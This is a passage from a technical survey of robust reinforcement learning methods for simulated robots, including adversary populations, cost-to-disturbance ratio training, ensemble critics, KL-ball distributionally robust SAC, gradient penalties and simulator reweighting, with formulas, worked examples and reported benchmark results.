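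A robot that walks east while the wind blows from the north or the south illustrates the weakness. If the adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may become unstable once the wind stops. Adding Gaussian noise to the adversary's policy doesn't solve this. If the noise is small, the robot can still predict the wind, and if it is large, the gusts cancel on average. In both cases, the robot doesn't learn that a strong wind may blow from either side for a whole episode. SAC adversaries have this limitation too, because they usually draw fresh Gaussian noise at every step.

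Vinitsky and colleagues propose training the learner against a population of adversaries. The program starts several adversaries from different random weights and picks one at random for each episode. The learner trains on every episode, but each adversary trains only on the episodes it is picked for. No term in the loss forces the adversaries to differ, but if the learner adapts too closely to one, another can earn more reward by pushing in a different direction.

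Their experiments used PPO rather than SAC, and the adversaries added up to 0.25 to actions between −1 and 1. The program clipped the two actions separately, so the learner could not cancel the disturbance by staying at the limit of its own range. The table shows the average return over ten seeds in held-out tests, where some body parts had high friction and others low:

| Robot | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Domain randomization |
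|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against a population of adversaries helped greatly on Hopper but hardly at all on Ant. In a separate Hopper test with changed mass and overall friction, training with one adversary gave a slightly lower return than training with none (1,094 against 1,182), while training with three gave 2,039. Domain randomization did best on two robots but failed on HalfCheetah, where its policy performed better at the lowest friction values at the expense of the rest. When the friction range was 0.5 to 1.5 instead of 0.1 to 0.9, domain randomization became the most robust method on HalfCheetah as well.

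On Hopper, the benefit peaked at three adversaries and declined with larger populations. Every population size used the same total amount of data, so each member of a larger population trained on less, but the experiment does not establish that this caused the decline. Vinitsky and colleagues also leave open whether one adversary could provide the same benefit if it received a random input. For example, the adversary could use a random number, fixed for each episode, to choose whether the wind blows from the north or the south.

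In a SAC loop with a shared critic, the value of a state depends on which adversary acts next. The program should therefore store the adversary's index with each transition, use the same adversary to draw $u'$ in the target, and pass the index to the critic. Without the index, the critic learns values averaged over the population of adversaries, as it does with Stanton and colleagues' two adversaries.

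### An adversary that overpowers the learner

An adversary can also be so strong that the learner stops improving. The learner's return stays near its minimum, and the disturbance stays near its limit. The return without disturbance may also fall, because the buffer contains few examples of normal movement. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* illustrates this with 50,000 training steps from a simulated walking robot. Under ordinary adversarial training, the robot's torso was low and tilted in many of the states, with almost no forward speed.

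Adversarial training can be unstable and fail to converge even in simple linear-quadratic systems, where the next state is a linear function of the state and both agents' actions, and the cost is quadratic. *UACER* attributes this result to *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020).

A system with a single state variable shows how an adversary can break it. Let the next state be $s'=s+a+u$. The learner plays $a=-ks$ to bring the state back to zero, and the adversary plays $u=ls$ to drive it away:

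$$s'=(1-k+l)\,s$$

When the learner uses $k=0.5$ and the adversary uses $l=0.2$, the state shrinks by 30% per step. If a weak learner uses $k=0.1$ against the same adversary, the state grows by 10% per step. After 50 steps it is 117 times its initial size, and a quadratic cost has grown almost 14,000-fold. The critics then have to fit very large values, and one bad batch can ruin both policies.

The learner should therefore be able to stabilize the system before the adversary reaches full strength. In line with this, Yu and colleagues' adversary starts acting only once the policy's actions have little spread.

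### Charging the adversary for large disturbances

A fixed limit on the disturbance defines the uncertainty set, but it gives the adversary no reason to use less than the maximum. A penalty on the disturbance gives it one. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient in Zero-Sum Games for Disturbance Attenuation*, subtract the squared disturbance from the learner's cost $c$:

$$c(s,a,u)-\eta^2\|u\|^2$$

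The learner minimizes this quantity and the adversary maximizes it. The method builds on TD3 and uses the higher of two cost estimates, which is the cautious choice for a learner that minimizes cost. Lee and Lee report lower costs than with DDPG, SAC or TD3 when a simulated quadrotor follows a path under severe disturbances.

The weight $\eta^2$ sets the adversary's penalty per unit of squared disturbance, and the right value depends on the learner. Suppose the one-variable system has the cost $s^2+a^2$. Over a long run, each unit of squared disturbance can add as much as $(1+k^2)/k^2$ units of cost. At $k=0.5$ this is 5 units, so with $\eta^2=9$ the adversary's penalty exceeds the cost it adds. At $k=0.1$ it is 101 units, and the same weight barely restrains the adversary. The weight must also change if the designer rescales the cost.

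The same researchers avoid a fixed price in *Taming the Adversary*, which presents a method called cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training, or CoDRA. Let $C$ be the expected discounted cost and $D$ the expected discounted sum of squared disturbances. The learner lowers and the adversary raises

$$\ln\frac{C}{D}=\ln C-\ln D$$

The logarithm leaves each agent's best response unchanged and turns the ratio into a difference, which is easier to optimize. If $\phi$ are the learner's weights and $\psi$ the adversary's, the gradients are

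$$\frac{\nabla_\phi C}{C}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\nabla_\psi C}{C}-\frac{\nabla_\psi D}{D}$$

The learner moves in the same direction as in ordinary training, and only its step size changes, because the method ignores the learner's indirect effect on $D$ through the states it visits. The adversary gains from a stronger disturbance only if the cost grows by a larger percentage than the squared disturbance. Suppose it doubles its force, which quadruples $D$. If the cost rises from 20 to 50, the ratio of cost to $D$ falls, and the adversary is better off with the weaker push. If the stronger push makes the pendulum fall and the cost rises to 100, the ratio increases, and the adversary keeps pushing hard.

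To implement this, CoDRA trains one critic, $Q_C(s,a,u)$, on the cost and another, $Q_D(s,u)$, on the squared disturbance. It averages each critic's output over the batch, treats the averages $\bar Q_C$ and $\bar Q_D$ as constants, and uses one loss for both agents:

$$L=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{s\in B}\left[\frac{Q_C(s,a,u)}{|\bar Q_C|+1}-\frac{Q_D(s,u)}{|\bar Q_D|+1}\right]$$

Here $a$ and $u$ come from the current policies. The learner updates its weights to lower $L$, while the adversary updates its weights to raise $L$. Untrained critics can give negative averages, and dividing by a negative average would reverse a gradient, so the loss uses absolute values.

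The 1 in each denominator prevents division by a number close to zero, but its larger effect is to change when the adversary pushes. An undisturbed pendulum that starts slightly off balance already has some cost, so the exact ratio becomes huge when the disturbance is tiny, and the adversary would do best by barely pushing. With the added 1, the adversary in effect maximizes $(C+1)/(D+1)$, which stays finite. If the undisturbed cost is 10, doing nothing scores 11. In the example above, with $D$ rising from 1 to 4, the weak push scores 10.5, and the strong push scores 10.2 without a fall and 20.2 with one. The adversary is therefore most active where it can cause a sudden jump in cost.

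Lee and Lee tested CoDRA on two simulated pendulums mounted on a cart, with 20 seeds per method. The single pendulum's episodes always lasted 100 steps. On the double pendulum, an episode ended with a penalty of 10 if the tip dropped to 1 metre or below. During training, the adversary could push the single pole with a force of up to 2.5 and the double pendulum's upper link with up to 5. The tests applied a constant force or changed the masses. Lower costs are better:

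| Test | CoDRA | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, no force | 0.08 | 0.91 (random force) |
| Double pendulum, force 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random force) |
| Double pendulum, force 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| Double pendulum, force 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |
| Double pendulum, average over nine mass combinations | 0.89 | 1.28 (random force) |
| Double pendulum, light lower link and heavy upper link | 6.17 | 1.65 (probabilistic-action adversary) |
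| Single pendulum, no force | 1.91 | 0.59 (RARL) |
| Single pendulum, force 6 | 34.14 | 28.48 (RARL) |
| Single pendulum, average over mass combinations | 6.77 | 3.17 (domain randomization) |

On the double pendulum, CoDRA's advantage at forces up to 4 was large compared with the variation between seeds. At a force of 4, the pendulum fell in 8% of episodes with CoDRA, compared with 54% to 100% for methods trained without a random force. At a force of 6, beyond the training limit, it fell in 78% of episodes with CoDRA, whose lead over RARL was marginal. CoDRA had the lowest cost in eight of the nine mass combinations, but its average cost over all nine was not statistically distinguishable from the average for training with a random force. On the single pendulum, CoDRA had no advantage over the best alternative in any of the tests listed.

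*Taming the Adversary* does not explain why the benefit is concentrated in the task where falls end the episode. The jump in cost described above is one possible reason. In the comparison with RARL, the training schedule differs as well as the objective. Both adversaries had the same force limit, but RARL trained its agents in alternating blocks of ten episodes, while CoDRA's algorithm updates both at every step. The ratio therefore may not account for the whole gap.

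CoDRA also offers no formal guarantee, because it evaluates the ratio only for the adversary it has trained, whereas H-infinity control bounds it for the worst possible disturbance. All the experiments used DDPG, so a SAC version needs testing. The logarithm requires a positive cost, so rewards have to be converted to costs, and the cost critic should exclude entropy bonuses. Dividing the Q-values by their average also makes SAC's entropy term relatively stronger, so the temperature has to adjust. A designer could normalize only the adversary's loss, since the learner's update direction does not depend on $D$.

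### Adjusting the adversary to the learner

When the adversary changes actions, the program can adjust the adversary's influence directly. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* first tests fixed blends. When the adversary supplied 20% of each action, returns in the training environment dropped significantly on tasks such as Hopper and HalfCheetah. A 1% share preserved performance but gave less robustness to changed masses in most environments. Between these values, performance generally fell as the share rose, though not steadily, so a good fixed value is hard to find.

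The method, A2P-SAC, starts with a 10% share and adjusts it during training. At each step it measures the distance between the learner's action and the adversary's, compares this with a moving average $\bar d$, and changes the share $\rho$ by

$$\rho\leftarrow\rho+\kappa\,\operatorname{sgn}(\bar d-d)\,\sigma(|\bar d-d|)$$

Here $\kappa$ is a learning rate and $\sigma$ controls how the size of the change depends on the difference. The formula increases the adversary's share when the two actions are closer than usual, but the accompanying explanation describes a weaker attack in that case. Anyone who reimplements the method should therefore check the published code.

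Over 1 million training steps on each of four robots, A2P-SAC's returns stayed close to ordinary SAC's on most tasks and varied less than those of the version with a fixed share. In tests on 121 combinations of mass and friction per robot, A2P-SAC was more robust than both SAC and the fixed-share version on all four robots, most clearly on Hopper and Walker. It also beat a version with a randomly chosen share. The moving average's momentum mattered little. On Hopper, average returns ranged from 2,678 to 3,043 across six momentum settings, with standard deviations of 300 to 857.

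The distance between two actions is only a rough guide to harm. Very different motor commands may have the same effect while a leg is in the air, and a small difference may make the robot fall when it is barely balanced.

RACER, the method presented in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, instead looks at the robot's state. It gives the adversary the reward

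$$r_a=-\left(r+\sum_i\beta_iR_i(s)\right)$$

Each $R_i$ measures how far one quantity has crossed a risk threshold, and the non-negative weights $\beta_i$ adapt during training. For the walking robot, risk increases when the torso is lower than 1.2, when it is not fully upright, or when its speed exceeds 2. The adversary loses reward in these states, which discourages it from pushing a robot that is already falling. On the Walker-Run task, this gave higher and less variable returns than an adversary with no risk penalty. Making the adversary stronger in risky states had the opposite effect and badly disrupted training.

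The designer has to choose the thresholds carefully. In a task that rewards running, treating a speed above 2 as a risk means the adversary loses reward when the robot runs well. An adversary that avoids risky states also stops searching for the worst case, so the learner may never train on the push that would make a stumbling robot fall. The return during training therefore overstates the worst-case return, which has to be measured separately against a newly trained adversary.

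### An adversary that is too sharp too early

An adversary can destabilize training even if its force is modest. If it always chooses the most harmful disturbance, a small change in the critic can change the direction of that disturbance, and the learner has to start adapting again. Early in training, the critic is also often wrong about which disturbance is worst. In the training curves, the learner's performance improves and then drops suddenly when the adversary changes direction, although the average force stays the same.

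Reddi, Tölle and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with QARL, presented in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*. As *UACER* describes it, QARL uses a temperature to control how rational the adversary is and trains the learner against increasingly rational ones. An adversary with temperature $\beta$ favours disturbances in proportion to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{Q(s,a,u)}{\beta}\right)$$

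Suppose three disturbances would leave the learner with Q-values of 100, 80 and 20. At a temperature of 10, the adversary picks the worst one 99.7% of the time, and the learner's expected value is about 20. At a temperature of 100, it picks the worst about half the time, for an expected value of about 54. At a very high temperature, it chooses uniformly, and the expected value is about 67. Lowering the temperature moves the learner gradually from random disturbances to the worst case without changing the force limit.

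*UACER* lists settings for QARL that describe a gamma distribution whose concentration parameter falls from 50 to 1 while its rate parameter stays at 1,000. If this is the distribution of temperatures, their mean falls from 0.05 to 0.001. These values are hard to interpret alone because a temperature's effect depends on its size relative to the differences between Q-values. The settings also include a minimum return for each task and a limit on how far the distribution can move at each update, which suggests that the curriculum advances only while the learner is performing well enough.

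SAC already trains each policy towards a distribution of this form, so a designer can build the curriculum by scheduling the adversary's temperature. The designer has to turn off automatic temperature tuning for the adversary, because it would push the temperature back towards the value that gives the target entropy.

The tests reported in *UACER* give only weak evidence that QARL helps. Against an adversary trained after the learner was frozen, QARL scored higher than RARL on two tasks and lower on two, and every difference was smaller than the reported spread. CAT, which increases the adversary's strength on a fixed schedule between 20% and 80% of training, scored below both on three of the four tasks. These results come from another group's runs, and CAT's adversary acted through the learner's own actions rather than through outside forces.

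### Critics that disagree

The remedies so far change what the adversary does, but training can also fail because the critics adapt too slowly when the adversary changes. If the two critics correct their old estimates at different speeds, the gap between their estimates grows, and the learner's return can drop sharply from one evaluation to the next.

SAC uses the lower of its two critics' estimates, so this difference between them biases its value estimates downward. Suppose both critics are correct on average and have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lower estimate is then about 0.56 too low on average. If this happens at every step, the errors add up through the Bellman equation to about 56 at a discount factor of 0.99. The learner may then avoid good actions merely because the critics' estimates for them differ.

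RACER adds a penalty to the critics' loss for disagreement:

$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\left[\frac{(Q_1-Q_2)^2}{4(S+\delta)}\right]$$

Here $S$ is the average size of the Q-values in the data and $\delta$ is a small constant. Dividing by $S$ only partly achieves its purpose of making the penalty independent of the reward scale. If all rewards become ten times larger, the penalty grows tenfold while the squared Bellman error grows a hundredfold.

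The recommended weight, $\lambda=10^{-4}$, is also very small. If the critics estimate 58 and 62, and the target and $S$ are both 60, then under the printed formula the Bellman error pulls each critic towards the target more than a million times as strongly as the penalty does. Unless the implementation differs from the formula, the penalty should have almost no effect.

The reported sensitivity test is inconclusive. On Walker-Run, the average return across changed physical parameters was 214 without the penalty, 239 at $\lambda=10^{-5}$, 264 at $10^{-4}$, 205 at $10^{-3}$ and 216 at $10^{-2}$, with standard deviations of about 50 over five seeds. This pattern is irregular enough that it could be due to chance. In the ablation curves, the risk term mainly sped up early learning, the consistency penalty mainly reduced variation, and the full method did best.

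UACER, from the same group, replaces each agent's two critics with five and drops the pessimistic minimum. It uses their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation, both in the Bellman target and in the policy update:

$$Q_E=\mu_Q+\beta(n)\,\sigma_Q,\qquad \beta(n)=0.85\,e^{-3n/N}+0.15$$

Here $n$ is the current training iteration and $N$ is the total number of iterations, so the multiplier falls from 1 to about 0.34 halfway through training and 0.19 at the end. The critics start from different random weights and use randomly chosen activation functions so that they don't all make the same errors.

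Suppose all five critics estimate one action's value at 100, but their estimates for another are 75, 85, 90, 100 and 115. The second set of estimates has a mean of 93 and a standard deviation of about 15. Early in training, UACER assigns the second action a value of about 108, so the learner prefers it and collects data that can resolve the disagreement. By the end of training, that value is about 96, and the learner prefers the first action. If UACER used the minimum estimate instead, the second action's value would be 75 throughout. The adversary's critics use the same rule as the learner's, so early in training the adversary also tries disturbances whose effects are uncertain.

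The ablations support this optimism. Replacing the rule with the minimum hurt performance more than removing the ensemble or the measures that keep the critics different. Three pessimistic versions also did worse on all four tasks. Adding critics improved performance up to about five, after which it levelled off or declined. *UACER* also includes a convergence theorem, but it gives little assurance in practice because it assumes that every critic is correct on average. Its proof also treats the critics' mean as exact, even though the mean of five independent critics still has about 45% of a single critic's standard deviation.

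The two papers share two tasks and use the same final test, in which a new adversary trains against the frozen learner. Higher returns are better:

| Method | Walker-Run | Cheetah-Run |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 268 ± 52 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 293 ± 42 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 310 ± 27 |
| UACER | 342 ± 8 | 313 ± 30 |

UACER's gain on Walker-Run is clear, but on Cheetah-Run the ranges overlap. Its advantage was largest on two harder tasks. It scored 97 on Hopper-Hop, where no other method exceeded 15, and 335 on a cart-pole task with sparse rewards, where QARL scored 111. RACER's other results are less convincing. On Hopper-Stand it averaged 190 with a standard deviation of 191, and on a cart-pole balancing task it matched RARL and QARL at about 498.

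The two papers give identical numbers for RARL and QARL in the table, but one calls the figures after the ± signs standard errors and the other calls them standard deviations. With five seeds, the standard deviation is about 2.2 times the standard error.

*UACER* also measures stability directly, as the average percentage drop in return between consecutive evaluations. On the sparse cart-pole task, the drop was 17% with UACER and 36% with QARL. On Walker-Run, it was 1.7% with UACER and at least 3.2% with every other method. On Cheetah-Run, however, UACER's drop was 7.7%, larger than every other method's except QARL's, and ordinary SAC had the smallest, at 4.5%. UACER also trains ten critics instead of four for the two agents, although updating them in parallel can limit the extra time.

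## Computing the worst case without a trained adversary

A learned adversary finds harmful dynamics by trial and error. For some uncertainty sets, a program can instead compute the worst case directly from the critic and a model of the next state, which avoids the instability of training a second agent. The set must be rectangular, so that the worst case can be computed separately for each state and action, and its shape must be simple enough for that worst case to have a formula. The designer must also describe the model error as a distance between next states or between their distributions, which suits some errors better than others.

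### The KL ball and its dual

*DR-SAC* measures the distance between two next-state distributions by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^0)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{p^0(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions agree, and it grows as $p$ gives more weight to outcomes that are rare under $p^0$. For each state and action, the uncertainty set is a KL ball, which contains every distribution within a radius $\delta$ of the nominal one:

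$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a}=\left\{p:\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^0_{s,a})\le\delta\right\}$$

Suppose the next state is worth 100 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so its expected value is 90. Raising the probability of the bad outcome to $q$ costs a divergence of

$$q\ln\frac{q}{0.1}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.9}$$

With a radius of 0.1, $q$ can rise to about 0.257, which lowers the expected value to about 74. Making the bad outcome certain would take a radius of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3.

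With continuous states, the minimum ranges over infinitely many distributions. A Lagrange multiplier $\beta\ge0$, which acts as a price on divergence, reduces this to a problem with one variable. For a fixed $\beta$, the program minimizes

$$\sum_x p(x)V(x)+\beta\left(\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{p^0(x)}-\delta\right)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $p(x)$ to zero, while keeping the total probability at 1, gives

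$$p^*(x)=\frac{p^0(x)\,e^{-V(x)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{p^0}\left[e^{-V/\beta}\right]}$$

Bad outcomes gain weight exponentially, and a smaller $\beta$ sharpens the effect. Substituting $p^*$ back leaves an expression that depends only on $\beta$ and the nominal distribution. The original problem is convex, so the highest value of this expression equals the minimum:

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\mathbb{E}_p[V(s')]=\max_{\beta\ge0}\left\{-\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{p^0}\left[e^{-V(s')/\beta}\right]-\beta\delta\right\}$$

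In the example, the right-hand side reaches its maximum of 74.3 at $\beta$ of about 88. It is 70.3 at $\beta=50$ and 67.4 at $\beta=200$. Any other $\beta$ gives too low a value, so a poor estimate of $\beta$ makes the learner too cautious. A poorly trained adversary has the opposite effect, because it understates the worst case.

The models in the KL ball can only reweight outcomes that are possible under the nominal model. A deterministic simulator has one next state for each state and action, so its KL ball contains no other dynamics at any radius. If the nominal model has Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, shifting the mean by $d$ gives a KL divergence of $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$.

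When full force is applied for 0.02 seconds in the earlier cart example, the nominal cart gains 0.10 m/s and the heaviest real one gains 0.08 m/s. A radius of 0.5 covers the heaviest cart if the nominal velocity has noise of 0.02 m/s, but the radius must be 2 if the noise is 0.01 m/s. Either radius also permits the same 0.02 m/s shift when the control force is zero, so the set has the same excess as the fixed 1 N limit.

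### The DR-SAC update

DR-SAC puts the dual formula into the critic's target. The value of a state includes the entropy bonus:

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a|s)\right]$$

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{\beta\ge0}\left\{-\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p^0_{s,a}}\left[e^{-V(s')/\beta}\right]-\beta\delta\right\}$$

As in the shifted-target loop, the losses for the policy and temperature remain SAC's own.

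The best $\beta$ depends on the state and action, and solving for it separately at each pair is slow. DR-SAC instead trains a network $g(s,a)$ to output $\beta$ for any pair, by raising the average of the dual expression over the batch. The best function $g$ would pick the best $\beta$ at every pair, but a real network only approximates that function.

On a pendulum task, ordinary SAC trained in 1.7 minutes, DR-SAC with the shared network in 4.7 minutes, and a version with separate optimizations in 260 minutes. The two robust versions performed about equally well under moderate changes to the pendulum's mass, and the shared network did better under small changes to its length.

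DR-SAC learns offline, from a fixed set of recordings without further access to the system. A continuous system almost never visits exactly the same state and action twice, so each pair has only one recorded next state. With one sample, the dual expression becomes $V(s')-\beta\delta$, which is largest at $\beta=0$. This maximum gives the ordinary target, with no robustness.

The program therefore trains a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to generate samples resembling its training data, to produce several plausible next states for each pair. One update is then:

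```
draw a batch of (s, a, r, s') from the recordings
generator:  fit it to produce s' from (s, a)
x_1 ... x_m = generated next states for each (s, a)
F(s, a) = -g(s,a) ln[ mean of exp(-V_target(x_i) / g(s,a)) ]
          - g(s,a) δ
repeat 5 times:  change g to raise the batch average of F
y = r + γ F(s, a)
critics:    reduce (Q(s, a) - y)²
value network, policy, temperature:  as in SAC
```

An implementation should subtract the lowest $V_{\text{target}}(x_i)$ before taking exponentials and add it back afterwards. Otherwise the exponentials can all round to zero.

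The meaning of the radius also depends on the generator. The physics of a task such as Pendulum is deterministic, so the spread that gives the KL ball its size comes from the generator. The same $\delta$ is a weaker requirement when the generator is narrow. The number of samples matters too. In the two-outcome example, ten samples miss the bad outcome 35% of the time, and the computed worst case then leaves it out.

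In the pendulum tests, varying the size of the VAE's internal code from 5 to 20 dimensions had little effect on DR-SAC. A diffusion model used in place of the VAE gave comparable robustness but took at least 4.5 times as long to train. Normalizing flows were unstable.

*DR-SAC* proves that an exact form of the procedure converges to the best robust policy, assuming a finite number of actions. The entropy of a policy over $n$ actions lies between 0 and $\ln n$, which keeps all values bounded. With continuous actions, entropy can fall without limit as the policy's distribution narrows, so the bound fails. The proof also assumes exact minimization, so it does not cover the networks and generator used in the practical algorithm.

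### What the DR-SAC experiments measured

All methods for a given task learned from the same million transitions, recorded from a trained policy with 30% or 50% of its actions replaced by random ones. A grid search selected the radius that gave the most robust results on each task, so the figures show what DR-SAC can achieve with a well-chosen radius.

| Task | Radius | Change at test time | Average reward |
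|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.5 | Length changed by 20% | 35% better than SAC |
| Cart-pole | 0.75 | Sensor noise of 0.2 or 0.3 | Over 75% better than SAC |
| LunarLander | 0.25 | Engine power changed by 20% | 240; every other method below 180 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 0.2 | Sensor noise | Best at every noise level |
| HalfCheetah | 0.2 | Rear-joint damping changed by up to 50% | Above 6,300; SAC fell below 5,950 |

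The headline claim that DR-SAC earns "up to 9.8 times" the reward of SAC comes from a single condition, LunarLander with engine power cut by 30%. Scores in that task can be close to zero or negative, so the ratio can be very large when SAC nearly fails. If DR-SAC scored no more than the 240 it reached with a 20% cut, SAC scored less than 25. On HalfCheetah, the gain was about 6%. The sensor-noise tests do not measure robustness to model error.

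The main robust competitor was robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), which limits the total variation distance instead of the KL divergence. It took 93 minutes to train on the cart-pole, 238 on LunarLander and 159 on Reacher, compared with 4, 36 and 32 for DR-SAC. Their robustness is harder to compare because RFQI used the radius that worked best for DR-SAC, and the same radius defines a different set under total variation distance.

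### Penalizing a steep critic

The dual formula becomes simpler if the nominal noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate and the value function is nearly linear over that range. The worst-case value is then

$$V(\bar s)-\sigma\sqrt{2\delta}\;\|\nabla V(\bar s)\|_2$$

where $\bar s$ is the average next state. The KL ball has turned into a penalty on the slope of the value function. A designer can apply such a penalty directly, with no generator and no optimization over $\beta$.

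Kuang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization*, do this with a method called SC-SAC. They let every coordinate of the next state move by up to $\epsilon$ and approximate the worst result by

$$V(s')-\epsilon\,\|\nabla_s V(s')\|_1$$

The penalty uses the 1-norm, which sums the absolute values of the slopes, because each coordinate can move independently. With two coordinates, slopes of 100 and −40, and $\epsilon=0.005$, the penalty is $0.005\times140=0.7$. The derivative must include how the policy's action changes with the state.

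This set corresponds to a limit on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For deterministic dynamics, the two objectives are the same. Unlike a KL ball, a Wasserstein ball can contain distributions that assign probability to next states the nominal simulator never produces.

Kuang and colleagues also subtract the penalty in the policy loss, and in their ablation both uses contributed to robustness. The policy update then has to differentiate a gradient, which adds computation.

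They tuned $\epsilon$ on Hopper and used the same value, 0.005, for every other task. Each test point is an average over 160 episodes from policies trained with five seeds. SC-SAC had higher returns than SAC when mass or friction changed, and almost identical performance in the training environment. It also outperformed SAC trained with Tessler and colleagues' probabilistic-action adversary on most tasks. That adversary lowered performance in the training environment on several tasks.

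Another test compared SC-SAC with domain randomization in cases where the designer had randomized the wrong parameter. Policies trained with random masses coped with changed mass but did poorly when friction changed, and the reverse held for policies trained with random friction. SC-SAC, which used neither parameter in training, was robust to both.

These results seem at odds with those of Stanton and colleagues, who found gradient-based shifts less consistent than a small trained adversary. SC-SAC uses the same kind of gradient, so it is also vulnerable to errors in the critic. But it never evaluates the critic at the shifted state, and it allows larger shifts. On Hopper's 11 coordinates, the total shift can reach 0.017, about two and a half times Stanton and colleagues' radius.

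Values of $\epsilon$ between 0.001 and 0.005 gave similar results, while 0.01 or more hurt performance. Kuang and colleagues suggest starting with an $\epsilon$ that makes the penalty about 0.5% of the original objective. The penalty accumulates over time steps. If it stays at 0.5% of the value of every next state and the discount factor is 0.99, it lowers the value by about a third.

### A penalty based on uncertain parameters

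Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, start from a transition model with parameters $w$. If the true parameters lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the nominal $\bar w$, the expected next value can fall, to first order, by

$$\epsilon\,\left\|\nabla_w\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\bar w)}[V(s')]\right\|_2$$

Their uncertainty set regularizer (USR) subtracts a related but larger quantity, because it takes the norm separately at each possible next state and then adds up the results:

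$$\epsilon\int\left\|\nabla_w P(s'|s,a;\bar w)\,V(s')\right\|_2\,ds'$$

This penalty is positive even if every next state has the same value, when a change in the dynamics could do no harm.

The convergence proof also limits the radius $\epsilon$. For one-dimensional Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a discount factor of 0.99, it requires $\epsilon$ to be at most about $\sigma/80$.

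SAC has no transition model to differentiate, so USR puts a Gaussian distribution around each stored next state and treats its mean as the uncertain parameter. In this form, USR guards against shifts in the next state, as SC-SAC does, rather than directly against a wrong mass or friction coefficient.

The adversarial version, Adv-USR, uses the critic to shape the set. It computes the slope of the value along each parameter and allows larger errors where the slope is steeper. In a toy task with two friction values and normalized slopes of 0.8 and 0.6, the set is an ellipse with half-widths of 0.8 and 0.6 times $\epsilon$. The fixed set is a circle of radius $\epsilon$, so the ellipse is smaller as well as differently shaped.

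Zhang and colleagues trained SAC with each regularizer and changed one physical parameter at a time. Their measure, Robust-AUC, is the area under the curve of return against the parameter, divided by the width of the tested range. Some of the results were:

| Task and changed parameter | SAC | Fixed circular set | Adv-USR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up: pole mass | 155 | 160 | 193 |
| Walker standing: torso length | 614 | 611 | 624 |
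| Walker standing: joint damping | 607 | 528 | 515 |
| Quadruped walking: torso density | 471 | 473 | 602 |
| Quadruped walking: contact friction | 684 | 768 | 970 |

Adv-USR had the best average rank on all three tasks, but its advantage on the standing walker was small. Plain SAC beat it in 2 of the 12 combinations of task and parameter, both on that walker.

The team also trained policies in a simulator with a single set of parameters and tested them on a real Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. Across 50 trials per method, the Adv-USR policy stood as well as it had in simulation, while the SAC policy failed to stand. In the walking task, the SAC policy barely moved the robot's legs. The Adv-USR policy moved all four legs and reached a higher speed, though it still did much worse than in simulation.

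### Reweighting a set of simulators

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) combines the KL dual with a group of simulators with different physical parameters. Its method, RAPO, uses PPO instead of SAC. The simulators provide the spread of next states that DR-SAC gets from a generator.

RAPO applies the exponential formula twice. First, it scores each simulator $k$ by $h_k$, the critic's average value for the next states that the simulator produces. Starting from prior weights $\rho_k$, it gives the simulators new weights

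$$w_k\propto\rho_k\,e^{-b\,h_k}$$

and adjusts $b$ until the KL divergence between the new and prior weights reaches a chosen budget. If nine of ten equally weighted simulators score 100 and the tenth scores 0, a budget of 0.1 raises the tenth's share from 10% to about 26%. Domain randomization would leave it at 10%.

The outcome would be the same if the tenth simulator scored 99.9, because $b$ increases until the weights use up the whole budget. Noise in the scores can therefore shift the weights as much as a real weakness does. Kim and Sreenath smooth the scores with moving averages, which reduces this risk.

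The second use applies the dual formula to next states drawn from the reweighted simulators. An "adversarial network" predicts $1/\beta$ for each state and action. Despite its name, it produces no disturbances and plays the same role as DR-SAC's shared network. Small errors in its output have little effect because the dual expression is flat near its maximum. In the two-outcome example, using a $\beta$ of 80 instead of 88 changes the answer by only 0.1.

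Anyone who reimplements RAPO should check the network's loss, because the printed version lowers the target, while the dual requires the $\beta$ that raises it. The printed algorithm also corrects each prediction by bisection, which repeatedly halves the search interval, so it still performs the search that the network was meant to replace.

The tests on a simulated walker scaled mass, inertia, friction or motor torque between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal. Between 0.8 and 1.2, RAPO's returns were close to ordinary PPO's. Outside that range, they held up better than those of PPO, domain randomization and RARL. Robustness fell when the simulators kept their prior weights, and generally fell when a search for $\beta$, limited to a set number of steps, replaced the network's predictions.

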